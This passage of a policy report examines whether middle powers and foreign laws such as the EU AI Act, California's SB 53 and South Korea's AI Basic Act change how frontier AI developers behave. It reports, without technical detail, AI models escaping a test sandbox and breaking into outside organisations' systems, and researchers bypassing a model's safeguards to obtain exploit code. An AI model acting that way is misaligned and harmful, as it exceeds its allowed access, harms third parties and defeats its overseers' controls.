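Middle powers could write an AI testing treaty without the United States or China, as other states did with the mine ban treaty. But by definition they host no frontier developers, so a promise to test their own frontier models would cover nothing. They would have to bind foreign companies that sell to them, or hope that a new norm changed behaviour in countries outside the treaty. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of injured children, and investigators could dig up and identify the weapons. A model released after a careless test leaves much less visible evidence. The withdrawals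 from the mine ban treaty also suggest that governments may abandon a testing pact if they come to think they need an untested model for their own defence.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who resisted | Who followed | What companies or non-members did | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain packs, Australia, 2012 | Tobacco companies, four WTO members | 26 more countries and territories by October 2025 | Complied, but only where the law required it | Court victories that others could rely on |
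| Payment for news, Australia, 2021 | Google, Meta, later the US government | Canada and few others | Google paid, Meta blocked news in Canada | How much each company needed news |
| Social media age limit, Australia, 2025 | Platforms, some US politicians | Several governments, with mixed success | Closed accounts, but most children stayed online | A popular rule with weak age checks |
| Landmine ban, Canada and allies, 1997 | United States, China, Russia | More than 160 members, then five withdrawals | Some non-members stopped making or selling mines | A forum without vetoes and a weapon most armies could spare |

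All these cases reached the second of the four kinds of influence set out at the start, because other states adopted the rule. None of the three Australian rules clearly changed what companies do worldwide. The landmine treaty came closest to changing a great power's conduct, but the American policy lasted only as long as each president wanted it to.

### First moves that failed

These four cases are well known partly because each had some success, so they make first moves look more promising than they are. Canada could easily have been the country in the table's first row. A Canadian parliamentary committee recommended plain packaging in 1994, eighteen years before Australia required it in shops. The tobacco industry argued that the plan would amount to seizing its trademarks under the North American trade agreement and entitle it to hundreds of millions of dollars. These threats strongly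 influenced Canada's decision to drop the plan, according to research summarised in *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*. Canada finally introduced plain packs in 2019, after Australia had won its case before the WTO panel.

A first move can also fail at home and still influence other countries. New Zealand passed a law that would have removed most nicotine from cigarettes, cut the supply of tobacco and banned sales to future generations. *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a new coalition government repealed the law, using arguments that tobacco companies often make. The idea of a generational ban survived in Britain, where shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 from January 2027 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*).

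The lists of followers are selective too. In 2017 Nepal's health minister promised plain packs by 2018, but the country still had none in late 2025. Panama's 2013 bill stalled after a sub-committee cited WTO rules on intellectual property. These cases are on record because a minister gave a speech or a legislator introduced a bill. A proposal that officials drop after a company's lawyers warn them may never become public, so nobody can calculate how often small states that move first succeed.

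## Have AI laws made elsewhere changed what frontier developers do?

Australia's rules on cigarettes, news and social media spread to other countries, but companies mostly made only the changes each country required. Since 2025, the European Union, California and South Korea have imposed binding legal duties on frontier developers, which have responded by signing a code, publishing documents and answering regulators' questions. There is much less evidence that any of these laws has changed a model or how a company releases it.

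### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, as the Berlin think tank interface explains in a policy brief. The lower tier covers almost every company that puts such a model on the European market. These companies must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what they need to know, respect copyright holders who opt out of data mining, and publish a summary of the model's training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the law's effect on developers who use Hugging Face, notes that the summary must follow a template from the AI Office. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

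The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply a model's parameters by the tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the Network tested in its pilot, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

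A model from 2024 that anyone can download is therefore well above the European threshold, though below the 10²⁶ that California and South Korea use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the European threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Developers in this tier must test for risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

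### The safety chapter and its signatories

The Act states these duties in a few general sentences, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says that developers of models with systemic risk can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act. A signatory works through roughly these steps before it releases a new model in Europe:

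1. It writes a safety framework that sets out how it will manage severe risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with hacking, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control.
3. It tests the model for those risks and, in most cases, brings in independent outside evaluators.
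4. It compares the results with its own limits and decides whether to go ahead. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report. After release it reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2025 that the safety steps in the EU's Code of Practice went "far beyond current industry practices". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected them to push companies towards safer practices. But each developer sets the risk limits against which it later checks its own results, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

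The Code also leaves developers a lot of discretion over near misses. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the AI Office will usually hear of one only if the developer decides that it has seriously undermined the model's safety case. The AI Office depends on that decision because only the developer can see the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, Google signed with reservations and Meta refused, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the AI Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

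### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year after the duties took effect, the EU's AI Office could ask developers for help but could not compel them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

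By then the office had an obvious first case. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

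On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

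In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the EU AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures about the break-ins insufficient.

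As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could start that month or slip to January (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a failed laboratory test is exempt. The Commission could reply that a test that ends inside another company's computers has taken place in real-world conditions. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe, and Cornelißen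 notes that the Commission declined to say which versions were.

Even the scope of the office's own testing powers is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, whereas Schwab and colleagues describe powers over models already on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the Act tacitly assumes a deployed model has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent that finds its own way out of a test fits neither assumption.

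Others doubt that the EU would persist if its rules became a serious burden on developers. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a developer that found a requirement too burdensome could enlist the American government to help it escape the Code. The AI Office questioned two of the most prominent American developers in August 2026, which is some evidence against this. But answering questions is a small burden, and Leicht's prediction concerns heavier demands, such as an order to withdraw a model. By early December the Commission had not publicly made any demand of that kind.

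### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

Even if the EU enforces the law strictly, whether people in Nairobi or Jakarta benefit depends on divisibility, meaning how cheaply a company can follow the rule in Europe alone.

Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that it is cheap for AI companies to follow Europe's stricter rules only in Europe. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, companies that complied with the GDPR had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, after which a second, weaker system made little economic sense. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers thorough risk assessments and disclosures and everyone else the minimum. The expensive part, building the model, is the same in either case.

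Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about the Code. Schwab and colleagues report Iradukunda's argument that signatories would apply the Code worldwide because its safety measures cover the model itself throughout and customising a model for each market costs too much.

The comparison with the GDPR is weaker than Christoph suggests, since many websites gave their stronger privacy protections only to Europeans. Frontier models could be harder to vary by region, and Christoph makes an exception for them. Christoph accepts that the EU's rules could shape practice elsewhere if they come to require changes to the model and the EU specifies them early enough. The two writers therefore disagree mainly about how much of the Code already requires changes to the model.

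Probably no single answer fits the whole Code, because a company can confine some of its measures to Europe much more easily than others.

| What the Code requires | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Reports to the AI Office and documents for customers | Yes, by sending them only there |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results describe the same model everywhere |
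| Protection of the model against theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping a second version of the model |
| Filters and identity checks around the model | Yes, by switching them on according to the user's location |
| Holding back a model that is too risky | Yes, by releasing it everywhere except Europe |

Security most clearly supports Iradukunda's view, because a company that guards its model better because of the Code does so for everyone. The filters support Christoph's view. They are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, so a company could run a stricter filter for a user in Lyon than for one in Lagos.

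Refusal training falls between these cases. Adjusting a finished model for Europe costs far less than training a new one, but running two editions adds expense because each needs its own share of the computers that answer users' requests. The law firm Slaughter and May says that serving different models to different regions is often prohibitively expensive for this reason. Leicht, who is sceptical of the whole strategy, also considers wholly separate AI products for the European market infeasible. In the invented example earlier, a company sold one version everywhere if a second would cost more than 30. On that scale, a filter that depends on location might cost 5 and a second model 40.

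Tests required by European law are harder to classify, because they may well affect what a developer does elsewhere. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability while preparing a European report has no duty to act on the finding outside Europe. But if it did nothing and the finding later came out, it would have to explain why.

EU rules can also affect whether a company prepares its evidence for the EU alone or in a form that regulators in Japan or Australia can use too. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the AI Office should require a standard summary of each evaluation: which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out its abilities, which statistics they used and which hazards they covered. Other countries could then judge the evidence without repeating the test. If the office accepts reports in any format, each country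 will design its own template and the company will prepare five packages instead of one.

An AI safety institute could contribute most directly to this part of the European system. Christoph suggests basing the format partly on what the Network agrees, and the Network's 2026 guide already covers most of the items on that list. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the Code requires companies to publish a summary only as far as necessary to deal with the risk. An institute in Nairobi might therefore find a standard format very useful but never receive a report that uses it.

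Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the Act's influence abroad fits experimentalist governance better than it fits Bradford's theory. In experimentalist governance, authorities agree on broad aims, try different ways of reaching them, compare the results and revise the rules. Market size matters less in this process, which helps small countries, but companies also have much less reason to do anything they dislike.

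### What the developers actually changed

Most developers' safety frameworks came before the Code, which suggests that the Code did not create them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Meta and xAI produced theirs in February 2025, five months before the Code was final. When the EU required a framework with levels of risk and matching safeguards, it was largely writing down what the leading companies already did.

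Two later changes may reflect the Code's influence. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made it a compulsory risk. The timing fits European influence, although the company's researchers had been studying manipulation before that. xAI, which had published only a draft framework, released a fuller version in August 2025, a few weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. It had promised that version for May, so the Code may have sped up the release or made no difference.

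In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks. Three months later the Code required signatories to assess manipulation, and OpenAI signed. If OpenAI is complying, it now assesses a model it sells worldwide for a risk that only Europe, and not its own framework, requires it to track. This could be the best example of the EU making a developer do something it had chosen not to do, but outsiders can't check it because the Model Reports are confidential.

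Slaughter and May names Anthropic as a company that has already made a worldwide change to comply with EU rules. One example is weak support for a general claim, but it shows that the outcome Iradukunda predicts can happen. A mention of the Act in a company's policies would be even weaker evidence. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, makes this point, arguing that the test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes and hold someone to account.

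Developers have also responded to European law by delaying products in Europe or withholding them. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its image-handling models in the EU, and it wrote the exclusion into the licence. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until about two months later.

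The duties on general-purpose models cannot have caused any of these delays, because they began only in August 2025. Privacy law was the main issue for Bard and for Meta. But the delays show how easily a developer can release a model at different times in different markets. The law may then delay a model's release in Europe without changing the model itself, there or elsewhere. Slaughter and May expects the AI Act to cause more such delays, particularly where compliance requires changes to the model.

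A company can respond to one country's regulator by making some changes worldwide and others only regionally or nationally. After Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in the spring of 2023, OpenAI let users everywhere switch off their chat history, offered Europeans a form to object to the use of their data, and introduced an age check for Italians.

These events also allow a first check on Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast that parts of the AI Act would spread both through companies' choices and through other countries' laws. They thought companies' choices were most likely to spread the rules for "high-risk" systems sold by large American technology companies, since the draft they analysed contained no rules for general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so the central part of the forecast remains untested.

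The reasons behind the forecast have held up unevenly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the work lists them as a large market served by multinational firms, unusually strict rules, and a high capacity to regulate. The market is still large and the rules are still strict, but the EU's capacity looks more doubtful, with 36 people evaluating models from more than thirty companies. Other countries have been slow to adopt similar laws. CEPA found that Peru had two AI laws that echo the EU's Act, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament.

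### SB 53 and the question of who gets the credit

By 2026 frontier developers also had a law at home that required many of the same things. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
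- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law. Anyone can read it, including people in Kenya, so California's law is more useful to outsiders than the confidential part of the European system.

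SB 53 clearly resembles the Code, but its details suggest a more local origin. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had already tried to require safety plans from developers in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The 10²⁶ threshold matches President Biden's order of October 2023, not the AI Act. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found that SB 53's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the European regime. The Code could still have influenced the bill, since drafts had been public since November 2024 and Wiener added the duty to publish a framework on 9 July 2025, the day before the final Code came out.

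According to the same comparison, the two texts do share some gaps. Neither requires anyone to report near misses or to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. This is probably because both sets of drafters started from companies' existing frameworks and the promises companies had made in Seoul, though it could be a sign of copying. On the available evidence, SB 53 seems to have developed alongside the Code, with drafters on each side aware of the other.

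In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as compliant with the state's own requirements. The final law did not do this. If it had, a European text would have gained legal force in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI acted like the exporters Vogel and Kagan describe, which have already paid to meet a foreign standard and so lobby for it at home.

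A safety framework published in 2026 can satisfy both European and Californian law. If OpenAI publishes one, nobody can tell how much each law influenced the decision, or whether the company would have published it anyway. Researchers can separate European influence from Californian influence only by looking at duties that exist in one place. The EU's Code of Practice has several that California's SB 53 lacks, including outside evaluators in most cases, a report to a regulator before release, and an assessment of manipulation.

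Leicht doubts that the Code's transparency rules add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. That doubt is reasonable as long as SB 53 survives, but Congress may still override state AI laws. If it did so and put nothing comparable in their place, the EU's duties would be the only ones of their kind left for American developers, and they could then affect what developers do even if they change nothing today.

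Countries outside the EU can also influence its AI law. European lawmakers who worked on the AI Act said that the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI had directly inspired some sections of the Act, according to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*. The G7 adopted the code in October 2023, when Japan held the presidency. The United States also helped to write it, and officials may overstate its influence when they talk to a think tank that studies it. Still, few other cases of Japanese influence on American AI developers are as well documented. Japan, a middle power, led the drafting of the code, parts of it entered a binding law that covers a market of 450 million consumers, and that law now applies to OpenAI.

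### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, so it can cover a foreign developer whose staff are all outside Korea. A company whose model passes the 10²⁶ threshold and meets the two further conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for managing them, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act separately requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

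Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they have at least 1 trillion won in annual revenue (very roughly $700 million), 10 billion won in sales of AI services, or a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results and serves as the ministry's local contact.

The penalties are tiny by comparison, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglects the safety duty is first ordered to correct the problem and risks the fine only if it ignores the order. A fine of that size will hardly deter a company that earns billions, so the ministry's influence comes mainly from the order itself and the attention a company would attract by defying it.

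The Korean duties are also rather vague. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Act leaves details to later rules and guidelines, so its obligations are open to interpretation until the government specifies them. The Act's exemption for national defence and security also depends on a decree, so the government can change the law's scope without returning to parliament.

The Act gives the Korean AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks, but no right to demand a model. The ministry receives the safety results and issues the orders. The institute could become influential if the ministry asked it to check what companies submit, because companies would then have to satisfy its experts to comply with the law.

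Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and issue guidance, but it contains no fines. The Act is a statute, but Schwab and colleagues count no Japanese hard law that covers general-purpose models. Ministry guidance influences Japanese suppliers that want government contracts. A frontier developer that sells mostly to private customers has less to lose by ignoring it, although Japan's market is large enough that few companies would want to offend its government.

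| Jurisdiction | Computing threshold | Main duty on frontier developers | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | 10²⁶ | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
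| South Korea | 10²⁶, with two other conditions | Manage risks and submit the results to the ministry | 30 million won | In force, with fines on hold |
| Japan | None | Cooperate with the government | None | In force |
| Brazil | None | Test for and reduce foreseeable risks before release | R$50 million per violation, capped at 2% of revenue in Brazil | Bill in committee |

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. A senator introduced it in May 2023 and the Senate passed it in December 2024. It would require developers of general-purpose systems with systemic risk to document their tests and reduce foreseeable harms before release. The possible fine, R$50 million or roughly $9 million, is several hundred times South Korea's. The bill is still in committee in the lower house more than three years after it was introduced.

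The differences between these laws reduce their combined effect. The EU classes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, but the same model falls below South Korea's threshold. Schwab and colleagues suspect that the European and Korean duties may be incompatible for a company that operates in both places. In the invented example, eight small markets could lead the company to comply worldwide only because they shared one rule. South Korea, Japan and Brazil have each written a different rule, and only South Korea's places a binding safety duty on frontier developers.

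## What leverage do middle powers have, and what does using it cost?

Middle powers can put pressure on frontier developers in ways other than passing laws. Some make equipment that AI companies can't do without, others have land and electricity for data centres, and all of them buy software. But an AI safety institute controls almost none of this leverage, and a government that uses it against American companies risks tariffs, losing access to models its economy needs, or a split with its allies.

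### Six sources of leverage

Middle powers' most familiar threat is to keep a product off their market. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The threat also weakens as models become more useful. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A country can turn down a model and use a free one when the premium is small, but when it is large, a ban may hurt the country's own companies more than the developer. The most realistic demand is therefore one the developer can easily meet, such as sharing the results of tests it has already run.

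Middle powers are hardest to replace in chip-making. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, one of which is to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House considers this a source of bargaining power for the Netherlands. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chip manufacturer. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

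A country in this position could promise steady supply in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that several countries negotiate such a deal together. The deal would protect their economies but wouldn't make any model safer.

Helping to track chips would serve safety more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than twenty factories are needed to make AI chips, which makes the supply fairly easy to monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends letting chip-making equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. The Dutch and Japanese governments could make this a condition of their export licences.

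A threat to stop supply is much less credible. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". These countries' companies would lose some of their best customers, and American export rules already cover some foreign-made chip equipment that uses American technology. The Netherlands has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, but under American pressure.

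A supplier that cuts off a customer gives that customer a reason to find another source. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) notes that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

Sites and electricity for data centres are easier to offer. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuel, while Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates that reduce the energy data centres use. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models in return. Another host could ask for similar access, or make incident reporting a condition of a building permit.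 But companies can build elsewhere, and a contract with a developer doesn't stop the US government from ordering that developer to end the host's access.

Governments are also major customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or about 13.6 per cent of the EU's economic output, according to Brookings. Only part of that could go to AI, but the total is about 200 times the €10 billion of public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea reserve a share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and defence, and open those tenders to one another's suppliers.

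Several governments could put the same safety testing requirement in their contracts. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a requirement that applies equally to all suppliers would probably be easier to defend than a preference for local companies. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let public buyers consider criteria other than price, though Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions.

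Talent is harder to use as leverage, because a government can't order its researchers to come home. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for just over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss. A government can review such takeovers and pay evaluators better, but both take years to have much effect.

Finally, a middle power could act as a neutral evaluator or verifier. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of certain models, neither would trust the other's inspectors. A third country could instead check where chips had gone and how data centres were being used. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, lists this role among the main contributions middle powers can make. It also cites the Singapore Consensus, for which Singapore brought American, Chinese and other researchers together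 to agree on safety research priorities.

No such agreement exists yet, and a verifier can't force one. Chip monitoring isn't ready either, and *The Closing Window* describes it as still limited to prototypes and demonstrations. Neutrality has a more immediate use in diplomacy. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private talks in a crisis.

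| Source of leverage | Who has most of it | Who decides how to use it | What an institute can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU, Japan | Legislatures and regulators | Tests that a rule can require |
| Chip equipment and memory | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Trade and foreign ministries | Advice on tracking chips |
| Sites and power | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada | Energy and planning authorities | Safety conditions for permits |
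| Public procurement | EU, Japan, South Korea | The ministries that buy | Test requirements for contracts |
| Talent | Britain, Canada, France | Employers, universities, immigration ministries | Jobs for evaluators |
| Neutral evaluation | Singapore, Switzerland, Britain | Institutes for tests, governments for treaties | The testing itself |

An institute therefore controls little beyond its own expertise. Even in the last row, its government would have to negotiate the agreement, and the developers or their governments would have to let the inspectors in.

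### How Canada lost its digital tax

American retaliation led Canada to drop its digital services tax. The tax would have taken 3 per cent of any revenue above C$20 million a year that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and was backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks and threatened a new tariff. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax, which its parliamentary budget office had expected to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

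The talks resumed, but Canada gained little else from the concession. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, so few governments are more exposed to this kind of pressure.

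In August 2025, Trump extended the threat to any country with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, warning that it could face both higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States. Breton, a former European commissioner, had helped create the EU's law on online platforms.

Such threats don't always work. Britain kept its own digital tax in the trade deal it reached with Trump in May 2025, and the EU fined Google €2.95 billion that September. None of these disputes was about testing AI models, and a test costs a company far less than a tax on its revenue. But a ministry drafting a safety rule can't be sure that Washington will treat testing differently, and may weaken the rule as a result.

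### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government can also lose access to models without provoking anyone. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills, only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Most were American, and most of the world's governments had no access. Anthropic then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that less than two weeks later, the US government made the company cut all of them off.

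On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

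The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but it also says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. That left customers with no official explanation to weigh against Anthropic's.

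On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for their tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 became available to the public again.

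OpenAI faced similar pressure when the US government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Axios reported that both companies objected to case-by-case government decisions and asked for a formal process.

Cooperation gave middle powers no protection, which may be the most worrying detail for them. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended mentions American agencies and several companies but no foreign government. In under three weeks, American officials obtained a change to a model's safeguards that applied to users everywhere, and the EU has few documented successes of that kind.

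The next interruption could also last longer. American customers lost access to Fable 5 too, so they had a reason to want it back. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers install such controls, a future order could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access.

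Middle powers had some alternatives to the newest American model during the episode. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and free Chinese models could do some of the same work. But building an alternative doesn't remove the dependence on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and factories, plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Washington could restrict access to those chips too.

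### Washington's terms for its allies

A coalition of middle powers would be harder to punish than Canada was alone, but the United States can offer the coalition's members separate deals. Its main offer is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined only in late June, after Japan and South Korea, because France had at first opposed the move.

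In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described signing Pax Silica as a binding choice that would bar signatories from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the draft does not mention China and could equally apply to a club of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

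Members of a coalition would have to decide whether joint action was worth risking their place in the American supply chain, and they could easily disagree. Chatham House notes that aligning closely with a superpower can bring privileged access, but the junior partner may have to accept the superpower's rules. A country that has made such a deal is unlikely to join others in imposing stricter rules on American developers.

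### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht concluded in January 2026 that safety advocates should stop trying to influence American and Chinese AI development through middle powers. This objection applies to the whole strategy, not just to one law or treaty, and it rests on four claims that need separate answers.

Leicht argues that outside rules no longer bind American developers. He expects companies to enlist Washington against the EU's Code of Practice, and he dismisses a campaign for AI "red lines" at the United Nations because the UN has no real power when a major state objects. The only plan he considers ambitious enough comes from two safety groups, Conjecture and ControlAI. As he describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no government would agree to this, partly because each country could gain so much by defecting.

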